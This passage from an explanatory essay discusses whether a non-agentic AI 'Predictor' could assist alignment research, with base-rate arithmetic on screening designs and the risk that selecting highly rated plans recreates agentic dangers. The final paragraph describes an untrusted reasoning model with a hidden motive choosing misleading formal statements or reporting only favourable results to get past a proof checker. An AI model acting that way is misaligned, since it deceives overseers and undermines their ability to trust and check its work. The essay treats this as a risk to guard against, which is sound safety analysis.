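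A formal proof of safety would also have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably already solve the problem of aligning AI with human values. With a weaker definition, as in the Navier–Stokes case, a proof checker could accept a valid proof that a design avoids "harm" even though the definition leaves out the harm people fear.

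### The parts that may need less

Other parts of this research are closer to the judgements that a single pass can make. A Predictor could estimate whether a proposed design will fail, compare a new proposal with known mistakes, or predict which of two training methods will work better. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a model that made this last kind of prediction fairly well, with no written reasoning in its final judgement.

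As with the flawed payment program, one convincing failure is enough to show a design is unsafe. The scaffold could run many attacks against a small version of the design and record the results. For each weakness, the Predictor could then estimate in one pass how likely it was to persist in a larger version. Finding a new kind of attack might still take a long search.

A quick estimate is much better for rejecting designs than for approving them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed designs would work, and the Predictor rejects 95% of those that wouldn't and passes 90% of those that would. Researchers would then have only about 59 designs to study, but just nine of those, or 15%, would work.

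Generating more proposals could increase the share of approved ones that are flawed. If a program generated 100,000 proposals and still only 10 of them would work, about 5,000 flawed ones would pass along with the same nine sound ones. Repeatedly revising a flawed design until the Predictor approved it would have a similar effect. The 2025 paper warns that asking the system for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, because choosing highly rated plans can resemble maximising a reward.

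The Predictor would also have no examples of superintelligent agents, the most important case, because nobody has built one. Its estimates would have to come from weaker systems and from theory. It might confidently reject a design that resembled earlier failures and approve one whose flaw appeared only at higher ability. To notice such a flaw, someone might have to derive what the design would do under new conditions, which takes the long reasoning that the quick estimate was meant to avoid.

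This work doesn't need immediate answers, however, so people can do the long reasoning themselves and use the Predictor to judge individual steps. Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow human processes to supply the agency that the Predictor lacks. Researchers would choose which lemma to try next, ask the Predictor how likely it is to be true, and record what they learn. This keeps people in control, but the research can proceed only as fast as they can work.

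A faster option is to let an untrusted reasoning model look for proofs and accept only those that a proof checker confirms. The checker would reject an invalid proof even if the model had a hidden motive, but the model could still choose a misleading formal statement or report only the results that suited it. The Predictor could help people examine the statement. This would work only for questions that researchers can state formally. Even among OpenAI's October results in pure mathematics and related fields, fewer than half had formal proofs, and many questions about the safety of real systems are much harder to formalise.
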